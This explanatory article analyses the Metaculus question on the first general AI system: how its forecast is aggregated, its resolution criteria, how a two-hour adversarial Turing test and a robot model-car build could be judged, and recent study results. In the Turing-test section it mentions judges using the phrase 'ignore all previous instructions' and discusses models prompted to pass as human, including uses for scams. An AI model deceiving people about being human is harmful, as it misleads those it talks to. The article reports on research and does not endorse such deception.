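# The Metaculus question on the first general AI system

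## What the question asks and how to read its forecast

Since 23 August 2020 the forecasting website Metaculus has carried the question "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies the pace of AI progress, wrote it. To settle the question, a single AI system has to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to identify the AI, use a robot to build a complicated model car, and score 90% on both a broad knowledge test and a programming test. On 26 October 2026, the combined forecast of about 1,900 people gave even odds that somebody would announce such a system by 8 November 2030.

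People often quote this date as the Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Metaculus' own *Less Noise, More Truth* uses the same shorthand when it lists a question about the arrival of AGI among the most cited on the site. But two Metaculus questions fit that description, and their dates are more than three years apart. Besides the one above (the general AI question from here on), there is an older one about the first "weakly general" AI system (the weak AI question), which has easier conditions and no robot task. The weak AI question's date on the same day in October was 3 September 2027. A headline that mentions Metaculus and AGI could refer to either question, so it's worth checking which before arguing about the date.

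### From individual guesses to one date

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, where anyone can sign up and forecast. Users state their probabilities directly and stake nothing, unlike on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. Metaculus users receive a score, a place on a leaderboard and, in some tournaments, a medal or a cash prize.

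For a question about a date, Metaculus asks users for a probability distribution rather than a single year. Each user draws a curve that is higher over the dates they think more likely. The curve can have several humps with different weights. For example, someone who thinks the event will probably happen around 2029, but that the robot task could delay it into the 2040s, can put 60% of the probability in a hump around 2029 and 40% in another in the 2040s. When the event happens, a user's score depends on how high their curve was at that date, so the best strategy is to draw a curve that matches their actual beliefs.

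That incentive is weaker here than on most of the site. The general AI question stays open until 24 December 2199 unless it resolves earlier, and forecasters get no final score until it does. Metaculus reports that events it rates 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. That is a good record, but it covers only resolved questions, so it can't include this one.

The site produces a single forecast by averaging users' latest curves, with more weight on recent ones. It orders the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e^√n. If all 1,900 forecasts still stand, the newest 60 or so carry half of the total weight, and the newest 200 carry about nine-tenths. The number of forecasters shown beside the question is therefore a poor guide to how many people are behind today's date. The weighting also helps to explain how the date could move from February 2033, as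 of 20 June 2026, to November 2030 four months later while the displayed number of forecasters stayed at 1.9k, since a few hundred people revising their curves would be enough to cause the change.

### The median and the middle half

Metaculus displays the community median, the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the event will have happened. The two dates in brackets after it are those by which the combined forecast gives a 25% and a 75% chance. In October 2026, the span between them, called the middle half, ran from 26 March 2028 to October 2036.

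These three dates cut the forecast into four slices of equal probability:

- 25% on an announcement before 26 March 2028, which was 17 months away at the time
- 25% on the two years and seven months from then to 8 November 2030
- 25% on the nearly six years from there to October 2036
- 25% on everything later

Each slice is longer than the one before it, so the forecast is lopsided, with its probability concentrated fairly tightly in the next few years and then spread over a long, thin tail. A reader who remembers only "2030" misses most of this. The forecast gives even odds that the first general AI system arrives by late 2030, but also a one-in-four chance that it still hasn't arrived by autumn 2036.

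The question has an open upper bound, so users can put probability beyond the last date on the scale. In August 2025, the forecast table on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed 1.4% on dates after 2199. That figure effectively includes "never", because someone who thinks such a system is impossible, or that civilisation will collapse first, has no other way to enter that belief.

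A median also differs from a best guess. In a forecast with a long tail of late dates, the single most likely year tends to come before the median, and the average comes after it because a few very late dates raise the average a lot. Manifold, a play-money prediction market, has a copy of the general AI question and has displayed an "expected" date in 2036, which is an average. It would be later than the Metaculus median even if the two crowds agreed exactly.

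The median can also be a date that no forecaster thinks likely. Suppose half of the weight belonged to people sure of 2028 and half to people sure of 2045. The combined median would fall somewhere between those years, and would move by years if a few people changed sides. The real forecast is far less extreme, but disagreement between forecasters surely accounts for some of the width of its middle half. The published dates don't show how much of the width comes from disagreement and how much from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

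The day of the month means very little. "8 November" comes from a calculation on a smooth curve, and Metaculus omits the day for more distant dates, so the later end of the middle half is given only as "October 2036".

The forecast can include dates that have already passed, which may look like a fault in the site. In October 2026, the middle half of the forecast for the weak AI question began a month in the past, on 23 September. Some of this is probably left over from forecasts that users haven't updated. But a user can also have good reason to put probability on past dates, since a qualifying system might already be public without anyone having ruled that it qualifies. Whether that makes sense depends on which date the question's fine print specifies.

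### What a system has to do

Metaculus compares its resolution criteria, the published text on what must happen to settle a question, to a legal contract. Any background material on the page is there to help forecasters, and where the two conflict the criteria win. For the general AI question, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces them at length. There are four conditions, all of which at least some humans can meet, and a requirement that one system meets them all:

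- The system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation by text, images and audio files in which judges actively try to tell the AI from human participants.
- Given a suitable robot body and instructions that a human could read, it must assemble on its own a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
- It must average at least 90% on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, which covers 57 subjects.
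- It must reach a top-1 strict accuracy of at least 90% on the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test from 2021 by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues, which means that on nine problems out of ten the one program it submits passes every test case.
- It must be a unified system, able to do all of these tasks and report on its own work (by explaining an answer on the knowledge test, say, or naming the parts as it builds the car), and not a set of specialised parts joined for the occasion.

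Manifold's copy of the question keeps an older wording of the knowledge condition, which also requires at least 75% in every subject. A chatbot that passed the conversation, knowledge and programming tests would still leave the question open, because the list also includes a robot condition. People tend to forget that condition because "general AI system" suggests a chatbot.

The weak AI question has a list of the same shape with a lower bar. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened it on 18 January 2020, seven months before Barnett's; the username is presumably Aguirre's. It also asks for one unified system, which must do these things:

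- reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a chatbot contest that has since stopped running
- score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to when only common sense will tell (in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", what is too big?)
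- score at the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, working from nothing but images of the pages (in 2016 that meant a score of 600)
- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, called the Turing test the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent. An exam doesn't adapt to the candidate, but both questions include a judge, who can look for weak spots if she suspects that she is talking to a machine.

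### Existing, demonstrated, announced

The general AI question resolves to the date of the system's public announcement. Under the criteria, that is the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other report open to the general public describes the system and its capabilities. Readers tend to take the forecast as the date when a system will first have those capabilities, but the public may not hear about the system until later, and the first demonstration may fall on a different day from either.

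Suppose a company finishes training a system in January 2030, and in April the system builds the Ferrari in private. In September the company publishes a paper with the results of all four tests, and in the spring of 2031, after some argument, Metaculus accepts the paper as good enough. The answer is September 2030, because that is when the public learned of the results, even though Metaculus ruled on them later. Metaculus's "when" questions generally work this way. Forecasters predict the date on which the criteria are met, even if the decision and the points come later. It is therefore reasonable to put some probability on dates that have already passed.

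The median is therefore a late estimate of when the capability will exist, because the announcement can't come before the system exists and may come a good while after. The developers may keep the system secret, or nobody may have run the tests. Recruiting judges for two-hour conversations takes money and patience, having a robot assemble a model car takes more of both, and a company with a capable system might have no commercial reason to do either. Under the criteria, a credible statement from the developers can replace a demonstration, which reduces the problem a little, but the developers still have to make that statement.

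The system doesn't have to be cheap, for sale, or open to outside users. A press release about a system that only its developer can use could resolve the question, provided it describes the required capabilities and the claim holds up.

The wording doesn't quite settle which date counts when a system's capabilities are reported at different times. For example, a company might release a model in March with a long technical report on its conversation, knowledge and programming. In November, an unconnected university group might wire the same model to a pair of robot arms and report that it built the car. November seems the more natural answer, to sceptics and enthusiasts alike, because no public report had described a system with the full set of capabilities before then. But the criteria allow a system to be judged as qualifying after it has been described, so a forecaster who had put a lot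 of probability on the spring could make a fair argument for March. The middle half of the forecast spans more than eight years, so a difference of eight months hardly affects how to read it, though it could change forecasters' scores.

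## Judging the two-hour Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to come across as the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. Since 2024, researchers have reported that AI systems pass versions of this test, but those versions fall well short of what the first condition of the general AI question requires. The conversations lasted fifteen minutes at most and used only text, and the judges mostly made small talk.

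### The wording

The criteria, as reproduced on Manifold, require a two-hour test but don't specify who has to talk for two hours. A judge who faces one AI and five people could question all six at once for the whole session, or she could spend 20 minutes with each, in which case the AI would have to seem human for only 20 minutes. The more sensible reading is that every judge gets two hours with the AI, since a long test is meant to give her time to find a weak spot and come back to it.

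Participants must be able to send text, images and audio files, as people do in ordinary messaging apps. The audio is voice notes rather than a phone call, so the AI never has to reply in a fraction of a second. Nobody has to send a picture, but a judge who wants to win will ask for one. She might request a photo of the participant's left shoe next to a spoon, and then another from behind. A person with a phone can take both in half a minute, but an AI has to generate two convincing photos of the same shoe.

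The judges are instructed to ask "interesting and difficult questions" that favour the humans and to unmask the machine. Academic difficulty alone isn't enough. A tricky integral favours the AI if the judge is looking for the right answer, and favours the humans only if the judge treats being unable to solve it as a sign of being human. The wording doesn't require judges to know about AI, but those who don't will struggle to think of good questions.

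The design has to satisfy Metaculus administrators, who may also accept a "sufficiently similar" test. They would presumably accept one that ran for an hour and fifty minutes. A two-hour test using only text is a harder case, because judges would lose a whole category of evidence.

Oddly, the system must "reliably pass", yet a single demonstration is enough. These requirements are consistent if "reliably" describes the ability and the demonstration is only evidence of it. But one pass is weak evidence of a reliable ability, and we can't tell how weak because the criteria don't give a pass mark. People sometimes take one from Turing's prediction that an average judge would eventually have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, which amounts to fooling at least three judges in ten. A more demanding mark is for judges comparing one machine with one person to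 mistake the machine for the person 50% of the time, as they would if they were guessing.

### Barnett's stricter rules

Matthew Barnett filled most of these gaps when he wrote question 11861, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), whose median stood at 10 May 2029 on Metaculus in October 2025. Its rules don't bind anyone who has to settle the general AI question, but they are an obvious yardstick for the administrators, since the same person wrote both. They require that:

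- the AI communicates with the judges for at least two consecutive hours
- all the judges and all the confederates (the human participants whom the judges compare with the AI) have an expert-level understanding of contemporary AI and how it fails
- the judges make a good-faith attempt to unmask the AI, and the confederates to show that they are human
- at least 50% of the judges rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the confederates

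Administrators would also try to exclude tests with cheating, conflicts of interest or participants who ignored the rules. However, Barnett's newer rules are looser than the older criteria about media. They allow any format that permits natural language, so an AI could pass by text alone without meeting the condition in the general AI question.

To illustrate the pass mark, suppose ten judges each rank six participants, the AI and five human confederates, from most to least human. One confederate is 20% of five, so a judge counts in the AI's favour if she ranks it above at least one confederate, which means anywhere but last.

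Suppose five of the ten judges rank the AI last, three rank the same confederate last, and the remaining two each pick a different confederate. The AI passes because five judges rated it more human than at least one confederate, even though it got more votes for "most likely machine" than anyone else.

Now suppose one of the judges who had picked the engineer looks again at two photos the AI sent of "its" kitchen, notices that the window has moved, and ranks the AI last instead. Only four of the ten judges now count in the AI's favour, so it fails. It would fail even if all four had ranked it the most human of the six.

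This is a fairly generous pass mark. Judges who guessed at random would pick out the AI one time in six, but under Barnett's rule the AI still passes if they pick it out half the time. It also only has to seem more human than the least convincing confederate. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) found that judges recognised real people as human only 67% of the time in a two-party test, where each judge talked to a single partner for five minutes. If the same held for each of five confederates independently, the chance that a given judge would take at least one of them for a machine would be 86%. Experts with two hours to prove themselves should be recognised more often, which would lower that figure.

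The number of confederates matters too. If there is only one, half the judges have to rate the AI as more human than that person, so the rule becomes the same as the 50% mark.

Barnett's numbers also show that a single successful demonstration is weak evidence that an AI can pass reliably. If each of the ten expert judges independently has a 60% chance of spotting the AI, there is still a 37% chance that no more than five of them do, in which case it passes. A developer who ran the test three times would have about a 75% chance of at least one pass to announce. The administrators would therefore need to know how many tests the developer had run, not just the best result.

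### What the published tests have shown

The best-known passes come from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Each judge chatted for five minutes on a split screen with one person and one AI, then said which was the person. The 126 students and 158 paid online participants took turns as the judge and as the human being judged. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games when it was prompted to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same prompt, won 56% of its games. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36% and LLaMa won 38%.

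The researchers included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges could spot a machine at all. It won 23% of its games overall and 27% among the online participants. Those rates are close enough to the 30% in Turing's prediction that the administrators have good reason not to use 30% as a pass mark.

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) added a fifteen-minute version because five minutes is short. Judges couldn't end it early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which won 89 of 150 games (59%). LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%). Both results meet the 50% mark. This version had 205 online participants and a median of 22 messages per conversation. At that pace, a two-hour conversation would have about 176 messages.

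The available evidence doesn't extend far enough to support a confident guess about whether models would still pass as human in the second hour. The best comparison is LLaMa, since it had the same persona in both versions of the test and its judges came from the same recruitment site. Its win rate among online participants fell from 65% at five minutes to 56% at fifteen, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop could be chance, but both are in the same direction, and it would be surprising if more time didn't help the judges at all. However, *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people tried to tell real written group discussions from AI-generated ones, found that length had no significant overall effect on accuracy. Those people could only read, whereas a judge with two hours can ask questions designed to expose a model.

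The difference in judges between the five-minute games and the two-hour test matters more than the difference in length. In the five-minute games, 61% of judges' conversations included small talk about things like jobs and daily activities, and only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The few judges who typed nonsense or tried stock tricks for derailing a chatbot, such as telling it to ignore all previous instructions, did best. Jones and Bergen point out that these judges may have been more skilful in general, but an expert would surely try such tricks in the first few minutes.

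A commenter in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread named after the 2025 paper, tried the online version of the test. He asked both partners how many words were in the sentence he had just typed. The AI said eight and stuck to it when challenged, while the person correctly said nine. The commenter thought that Turing's original test might have been passed but that the stricter Metaculus one was still the useful measure for AGI. One game against an unidentified model proves little, and newer models may well count better, but it does show how differently a motivated judge plays.

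Evidence also suggests that experts would not do much better. Neither self-reported knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted a judge's accuracy. But the researchers did not choose judges for their expertise, and someone who uses a chatbot every day doesn't necessarily know how it fails.

Other experiments depart further from the condition. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes three-minute group chats in which people and language models all judged one another, and reports that people sometimes still took the models for human. It also summarises *Human or Not?*, an online game of two-minute chats that drew over 1.5 million players in its first month. For audio, the closest evidence is *Human or Machine?* (2026), in which people correctly classified spoken dialogues as human or machine 73% of the time. A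 voice note should be easier to fake than live speech, since the AI has time to prepare it. Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026) reports an experiment at Université Paris Cité in which the judges were AI models.

| Test | Length and medium | Judges | Result | Clauses left unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 2024 | 5 minutes, text | Lay participants | Judges took GPT-4 for human 54% of the time | Length, images and audio, difficult questions |
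| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | 5 minutes, text | 284 students and online participants | GPT-4.5 beat the real person in 73% of games | Length, images and audio, difficult questions |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | 15 minutes, text | 205 online participants | GPT-5 beat the real person in 59% of games | Length, images and audio, difficult questions |
| *Human or Not?*, as Di Maio and colleagues describe it | 2 minutes, text | Over 1.5 million players | Players took bots for human 40% of the time | Length, images and audio, difficult questions |
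| Di Maio and colleagues, 2026 | 3 minutes, text, groups of four | 17 people and 19 AI models | People sometimes took models for human | Length, images and audio, difficult questions |
| *Human or Machine?*, 2026 | Spoken dialogues | People classifying the dialogues | Judges were right 73% of the time | Length, images, judges' own questions |
| Paris experiment, as Qubit reports it | Up to 10 questions, text | 7 AI models | Judges took AI for human in 95 of 98 tests | Length, images and audio, human judges |

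All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they may understate what newer models can do. But none of the experimental designs comes close to satisfying the condition, and using a newer model wouldn't change that.

### Running a valid test

Paying people is not the main obstacle. Jones and Bergen paid their online participants $13.75 for about 50 minutes, or $16.50 an hour. If experts charged $200 an hour, a single two-hour group chat between the AI, ten judges and five confederates would cost $6,000 for the experts' time. If each judge instead talked privately for two hours with each of the six participants (the AI and the five confederates), the judges would need 120 hours in total and the confederates 100, which would cost $44,000. That is a tiny fraction of the cost of training a large AI model, but a lot for a university department.

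The private version is the better test. In a group chat, judges see each other's questions and can influence each other's verdicts, so ten votes may be worth only two or three independent ones. But the private version is far more tiring, since each judge would have to talk for twelve hours, probably over several days.

The Paris experiment suggests that replacing the human judges with AI models wouldn't work. Its AI judges mistook 17 of 140 humans for machines and recognised only 3 of 98 machines, so they flagged humans as machines more often than they flagged actual machines. In *Human or Machine?*, AI judges were right 45% of the time on average, much less often than the human judges.

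Confederates need as much care as judges. If they are paid the same whether or not judges believe them, some will give one-word answers, and the AI will beat them for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Paying them a bonus for each judge who recognises them as human would help. The organisers also have to decide how much the judges and confederates may have in common. Students were better judges than online participants in the five-minute games, possibly because they could ask each other about campus slang and lunch spots. Some common ground seems fair, as the test is meant to favour the humans. But if judges and confederates all come from the same laboratory, they can identify each other by office gossip, and the result is then weak evidence about the AI.

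Speed is a giveaway, because a language model can produce a page of text in seconds. Jones and Bergen delayed the AI's replies by an amount that depended on the length of the messages, limited each message to 300 characters, and made people take turns. Those restrictions hide many differences in timing between people and AIs. In a real messaging app, people send three messages in a row, interrupt themselves or go quiet for a while, and an AI would have to time all of this believably in a two-hour test in that format. A photo of the view from the window would give the AI away if it arrived two seconds after the request, even if the photo were perfect.

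Refusals are just as revealing, because companies train their chatbots to decline some requests and to admit to being AI. Some judges already exploit this by asking for something taboo. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in the Paris experiment, Anthropic's Claude at first refused to pose as a human and agreed only after the researchers explained that it was for a study. A developer could train a special version without these refusals, or the organisers could ban certain requests for everyone. A ban is simpler, but it would also deprive the judges of a good way to spot the AI, so the administrators might object.

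The AI also has to act human, which involves hiding what it can do. Judges were especially accurate when they based their verdict on a witness's lack of knowledge, since a person who has never heard of something says so. The persona prompt worked well enough for fifteen minutes, but Jones and Bergen had chosen it after trying five prompts and seven models. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so on their own. The criteria don't forbid such a prompt, and allowing one seems reasonable, since a machine that wasn't told to pretend would say it was a machine.

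The organisers also need to show that a pass is meaningful. The three-party format helps because the judge compares the AI directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. In earlier three-party tests of older models, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Including a weak chatbot like ELIZA shows whether the judges were paying attention. Registering the design and pass mark in advance and publishing every transcript would also help, by addressing the risk that a developer runs three tests and reports only one.

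### Who would bother

AI companies have the best models and plenty of money, but it's hard to see what they would gain from a two-hour Turing test. Jones calls the Turing test "a game about lying for the models", and a company that wants customers to trust its assistant may not want to advertise that it can deceive people for two hours. Customers are also more likely to ask whether the assistant can do their work.

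Academics have a better motive. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, with experts, incentives and a chance to practise, partly to estimate how well models could carry out long-running scams. Their platform already exists, so a research group with a modest grant could probably add images and voice notes.

Forecasters would also like an answer, though they have no particular reason to pay for a test. About 1,100 traders have used Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the year in which an AI that can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test will exist. Its description gives Barnett's rules as possible criteria.

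The most promising reason for somebody to organise a serious test may be the inventor Ray Kurzweil's old bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. In October 2025, forecasters on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) put the chance that an AI will complete it in time at 85%. The bet has its own rules, however, so even if Kurzweil won, Metaculus administrators would still have to decide whether the test was similar enough to count.

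## Judging the robot that builds a model car

The second condition looks easier to judge than the Turing test, because it doesn't take a panel of experts to see whether a model car is finished. A robot has to build a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 by itself, from instructions that a person could read. In the nearest result, a real robot finished assembling a toy in two out of ten attempts. The toy takes about five minutes to assemble, while the Ferrari would take a person about 30 hours.

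### The kit

The Ferrari 312 T4 won the 1979 Formula One championship. The condition doesn't name the model's manufacturer, but the obvious candidate is a kit that the publisher De Agostini sold in instalments. According to *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979*, an entry in the model-kit database Scalemates, the kit first appeared in 2014, and Centauria and Agora Models also sold it. The condition's "circa-2021" presumably refers to the version on sale around then, since neither the car nor the kit was new.

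Agora Models' *1979 Ferrari 312 T4* specifies about 450 parts. The finished model is 55 cm long and weighs 2.65 kg. Its body and chassis are die-cast metal, and its details are ABS plastic. The parts come painted, and the suspension works.

The instructions fill 12 booklets. The last, Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12*, ends with stage 112. Five of the booklets contain 326 numbered steps in 44 stages, so at the same rate the whole kit has about 830 steps. The last dozen stages are for extras such as rain tyres, a larger rear wing and display stands, which leaves about 750 steps for the standard car.

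In some of these steps, the builder only puts the model on the table, and in others she pushes three fuel lines onto three pins. Agora's specification doesn't include a building time, but at two to three minutes a step the standard car would take between 25 and 38 hours, plus drying time for the glue and decals.

Most of the tools are ordinary, such as a Phillips screwdriver, tweezers, a modelling knife, a round file and plastic glue. The table in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 02* lists 16 types of screw, from 3 to 13 mm long. Types J and N have the same diameter, length, head and colour, and differ only in the thread, because J goes into plastic and N into metal. The last booklet also uses types R, S and T, which aren't in the table.

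The parts don't always fit well either. In the forum thread *Deaugostini ( Centauria ) Ferrari 312T4*, one buyer, spirot (2021), found the wheels the hardest part because the rubber was so stiff. Some suspension screws needed a lot of force and some heat to go in, and still had play afterwards.

### What the robot has to do

The robot first has to read the instructions, and the text alone isn't enough. In Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 03*, the builder attaches twelve fuel lines to the injectors along routes that appear only in drawings and photographs. The robot may also need to read ahead. Stage 98, in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 11*, needs parts that come with stage 100, so Agora recommends reading stages 98 to 100 before starting.

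Some stages include spare parts. The first booklet, Centauria's *Build the Ferrari* (2014), lists five bolts for the front wheel, but the wheel takes only four. A robot that treated every leftover part as a mistake would waste time trying to find a place for the fifth bolt.

Next, the robot has to find the right part and turn it the right way round. The engine has twelve intake trumpets, six on each side. Those on each side differ slightly in height, and the builder tells them apart by the numbers on their packaging. A robot that received them loose in a tray would have to compare their heights instead. The fire extinguisher in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 04* has five parts, including the glass and the dial of a tiny pressure gauge. Fortunately, many parts have a notch or a semicircular pin and only fit one way round.

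The builder has to judge how hard to push the parts together. The two halves of the engine need a firm push, but the mesh on the trumpets bends if she presses on it. If a pin won't go in, she files the hole slightly wider and tries again.

Screws need similar care. The holes in the metal parts are already threaded, but in the plastic parts the screw cuts its own thread as it goes in. A robot that keeps turning after the screw is tight can strip the plastic. The screw that holds the front wheel has to go all the way in and then back out half a turn, or the wheel won't spin.

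The flexible parts are probably harder. The engine has twelve spark plug leads, and the builder widens one end of each with a cocktail stick, going no deeper than 2 mm. She then passes each lead in front of the trumpets and under a flange to its own pin. Much later, she cuts a piece of double-sided tape 2 mm wide and 5 mm long to hold down a cable joint.

The first stage includes the decals, thin films that the builder soaks in warm water for about 30 seconds, slides onto the front spoiler with tweezers, and leaves to dry for several hours.

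Finally, the robot has to notice its mistakes and undo them. The fuel lines run from four connectors stacked on top of one another, with a valve body above them. If a line has come loose from the bottom connector, the robot may have to take the whole stack apart. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as cutting a tube too short, tearing a decal or gluing a bracket on backwards.

### What the wording allows

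The criteria on Manifold require "general robotic capabilities, of the type able to" build the car. The car is an example of what such a robot can do, although building it once is enough to meet the condition. The rest of the sentence is mostly undefined qualifying phrases.

"Autonomously" rules out remote operation, as well as an assistant who picks up dropped screws or stops the robot when it reaches for the wrong part. But somebody has to open the packets beforehand, and how they lay out the contents greatly affects how hard the task is.

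*LABIT* (2026), a benchmark for industrial assembly, has three levels of difficulty for how the robot receives parts. At the easiest level a feeder supplies them, at the next they lie on a plate facing in any direction, and at the hardest they are jumbled together in a box. A person who sets out 450 parts in the right order and the right way round has already done much of the work. The middle level seems fair for the Ferrari, because each stage of the kit comes with its own few parts and a human builder would start by tipping them onto the table.

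"Appropriate actuators" allows any arms and hands, including ones the developer made for this job. The two-armed woodworking robot in *On-Demand Robotic Assembly via Differentiable Geometric Part Repair* (2026) has a motorised screwdriver and a screw feeder, and the wording excludes neither. That feeder only takes 25 mm screws, nearly twice as long as the longest in the Ferrari's table, so a developer would need a different one.

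Jigs are more doubtful. A frame that holds one particular part in the right place isn't an actuator, and a robot that needed fifty of them would look more like a production line than a general system.

"Human-readable instructions" clearly covers the printed booklets. A clearer manual written for the robot would probably qualify too, as long as a person could build the car from it. A program for assembling this kit shouldn't qualify, even though programmers can read code.

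Extra data about the parts is harder to judge. The woodworking robot recognises parts using a 3D file of each one. For *Manual2Skill++* (2025), a system that works from assembly manuals, the researchers marked the 3D position of every attachment point on every part by hand. The Ferrari's builder gets neither, so a robot that depended on such data wouldn't really be working from instructions.

The condition doesn't mention training. A developer could have people steer the robot through building the Ferrari two hundred times and train a model on the recordings. The robot might then build the car autonomously without using the instruction booklets. The administrators would have good reason to reject that, because the robot would have shown that it could build one car, but not that it could follow instructions. Practice on other kits should be fine, because human builders have it too.

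The question sets no standard for "satisfactorily". A sensible standard is the work of a careful amateur, a complete car with wheels that turn, suspension that moves and bodywork that fits. It needn't be flawless, since spirot called his finished model "very nice" despite the play in the suspension. The robot could also skip weathering (darkening parts with diluted black paint), which Agora describes as optional.

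Other kits make it easier to see how much "or the equivalent" allows. wixy500's *Build Blog* describes a 1:8 Ferrari Formula One car from the Rosso Corporation, in which small screws hold about 95% of the parts. The kit has no wiring or plumbing apart from the water hoses, so a robot that built it would have avoided most of the flexible parts, although the kit otherwise looks like a close match.

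LEGO's *Ferrari Daytona SP3* is also a Ferrari at 1:8 scale and has 3,778 pieces, more than eight times as many as the 312 T4. But the pieces click together and come apart without damage, and the builder never has to cut, glue or file anything. The LEGO kit therefore shouldn't count, and the Rosso kit is a borderline case.

A "sufficiently similar demonstration" is also enough, which presumably allows other objects of the same difficulty, such as a model ship with rigging. Administrators should be careful about how these phrases combine. If a robot built the Rosso car with parts from a feeder, a 3D file for each part and a few jigs, each concession might seem reasonable by itself, but together they would remove most of what makes the Ferrari difficult.

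### The nearest results

The best evidence from a real robot comes from *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026). Most robot models act on what their cameras show at that moment or shortly before. The researchers, mostly at NVIDIA, trained a model with a memory of up to 8,000 time steps and tested it on three assembly tasks with a two-armed robot. The longest task was a ten-stage assembly of a toy called Gear Bot. The robot finished it in 2 of 10 trials, and none of the three comparison models finished it at all. Across all three tasks, the robot scored an average of 79%, including credit for partial assembly, compared with 42% for the same base model without the memory.

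Memory should help the robot build the Ferrari, because the comparison models made wrong movements or skipped stages when two points in the assembly looked similar. The Ferrari has many similar parts, including twelve spark plug leads, four wheels and two mirrors.

However, the robot had already trained on the toys. The researchers collected five hours of real-robot data for Gear Bot, and six and eight hours for the other two tasks. In a test closer to the Ferrari condition, the robot watched a single video of a person assembling a circuit in an arrangement it hadn't seen, then copied it in 6 of 10 trials. The circuits take only about a minute to assemble, though, and the robot had trained on 20 other arrangements of the same pieces.

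*JARVIS* (2026) tests whether AI models can work from a manual, but only in simulation. The model gets a wordless LEGO manual and an overhead view of the table, and writes code to move a robot arm. Nine general-purpose models averaged 7.9 points out of 100 with basic tools and 14.7 with ready-made skills for the task. With those skills, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 22 on the easy tasks but only 10 on the hard ones, which required placing about ten bricks on average.

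The scoring is also generous. Part of the score depends on how many bricks the robot has placed, and a brick counts if it is within 5 cm of its target. On the Ferrari, 5 cm would be almost a tenth of the car's length.

Gaps in the instructions cause further trouble. *Manual2Skill++* tested models from the GPT and Gemini families on a manual with a page replaced by a blank one. They worked out between 22% and 64% of the assembly steps entirely correctly, depending on the model and the setting.

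Larger objects seem to be easier for robots. *FurnitureVLA* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that assembles full-size furniture in up to seven subtasks. Its average success rate in simulation was 80%, compared with 48% for earlier methods, and a real robot did only 16% worse on the hardest task. But this is a much shorter job than building the Ferrari, and the parts are far bigger.

ITZine's *Гуманоидный робот Xiaomi закручивает 9 из 10 гаек на автомобильном заводе* reports that Xiaomi's humanoid robot worked autonomously for three hours in an electric car plant and fitted 90.2% of the nuts. It took them from a feeder and repeated the same task each time. Magnetic interference made the nuts harder to grip and place. This could also be a problem with the Ferrari, since Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 09* includes magnetic imitation bolts.

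The evidence on small loose screws is thinner. In August 2026, the Chinese business site Caijing described a trade-show demonstration by Galaxea in which a robot picked out screws about a centimetre in size from among other components, put them into narrow holes and tightened them with a power tool. Caijing didn't give a success rate.

Two other results have more impressive numbers. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) covers a model from Generalist, but the 99% is the company's own claim. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* describes a system in which AI coding agents write the robots' control programs, try them on real hardware and improve them. The robots sorted pins, cut zip ties and installed graphics cards with a 99% success rate, but a subtask counted as a success if any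 of up to eight attempts worked.

| Result | Task | Success | Training and help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, real robot | Toy with ten stages, about 5 minutes | 2 of 10 trials | 5 hours of robot data on the same toy |
| *FurnitureVLA*, simulation and real robot | Furniture, up to 7 subtasks | 80% in simulation, 16% drop on the hardest real task | Training on the subtasks |
| *JARVIS*, simulation | LEGO, 1 to 29 bricks | 14.7 points out of 100 | No robot training on the task, but ready-made skills |
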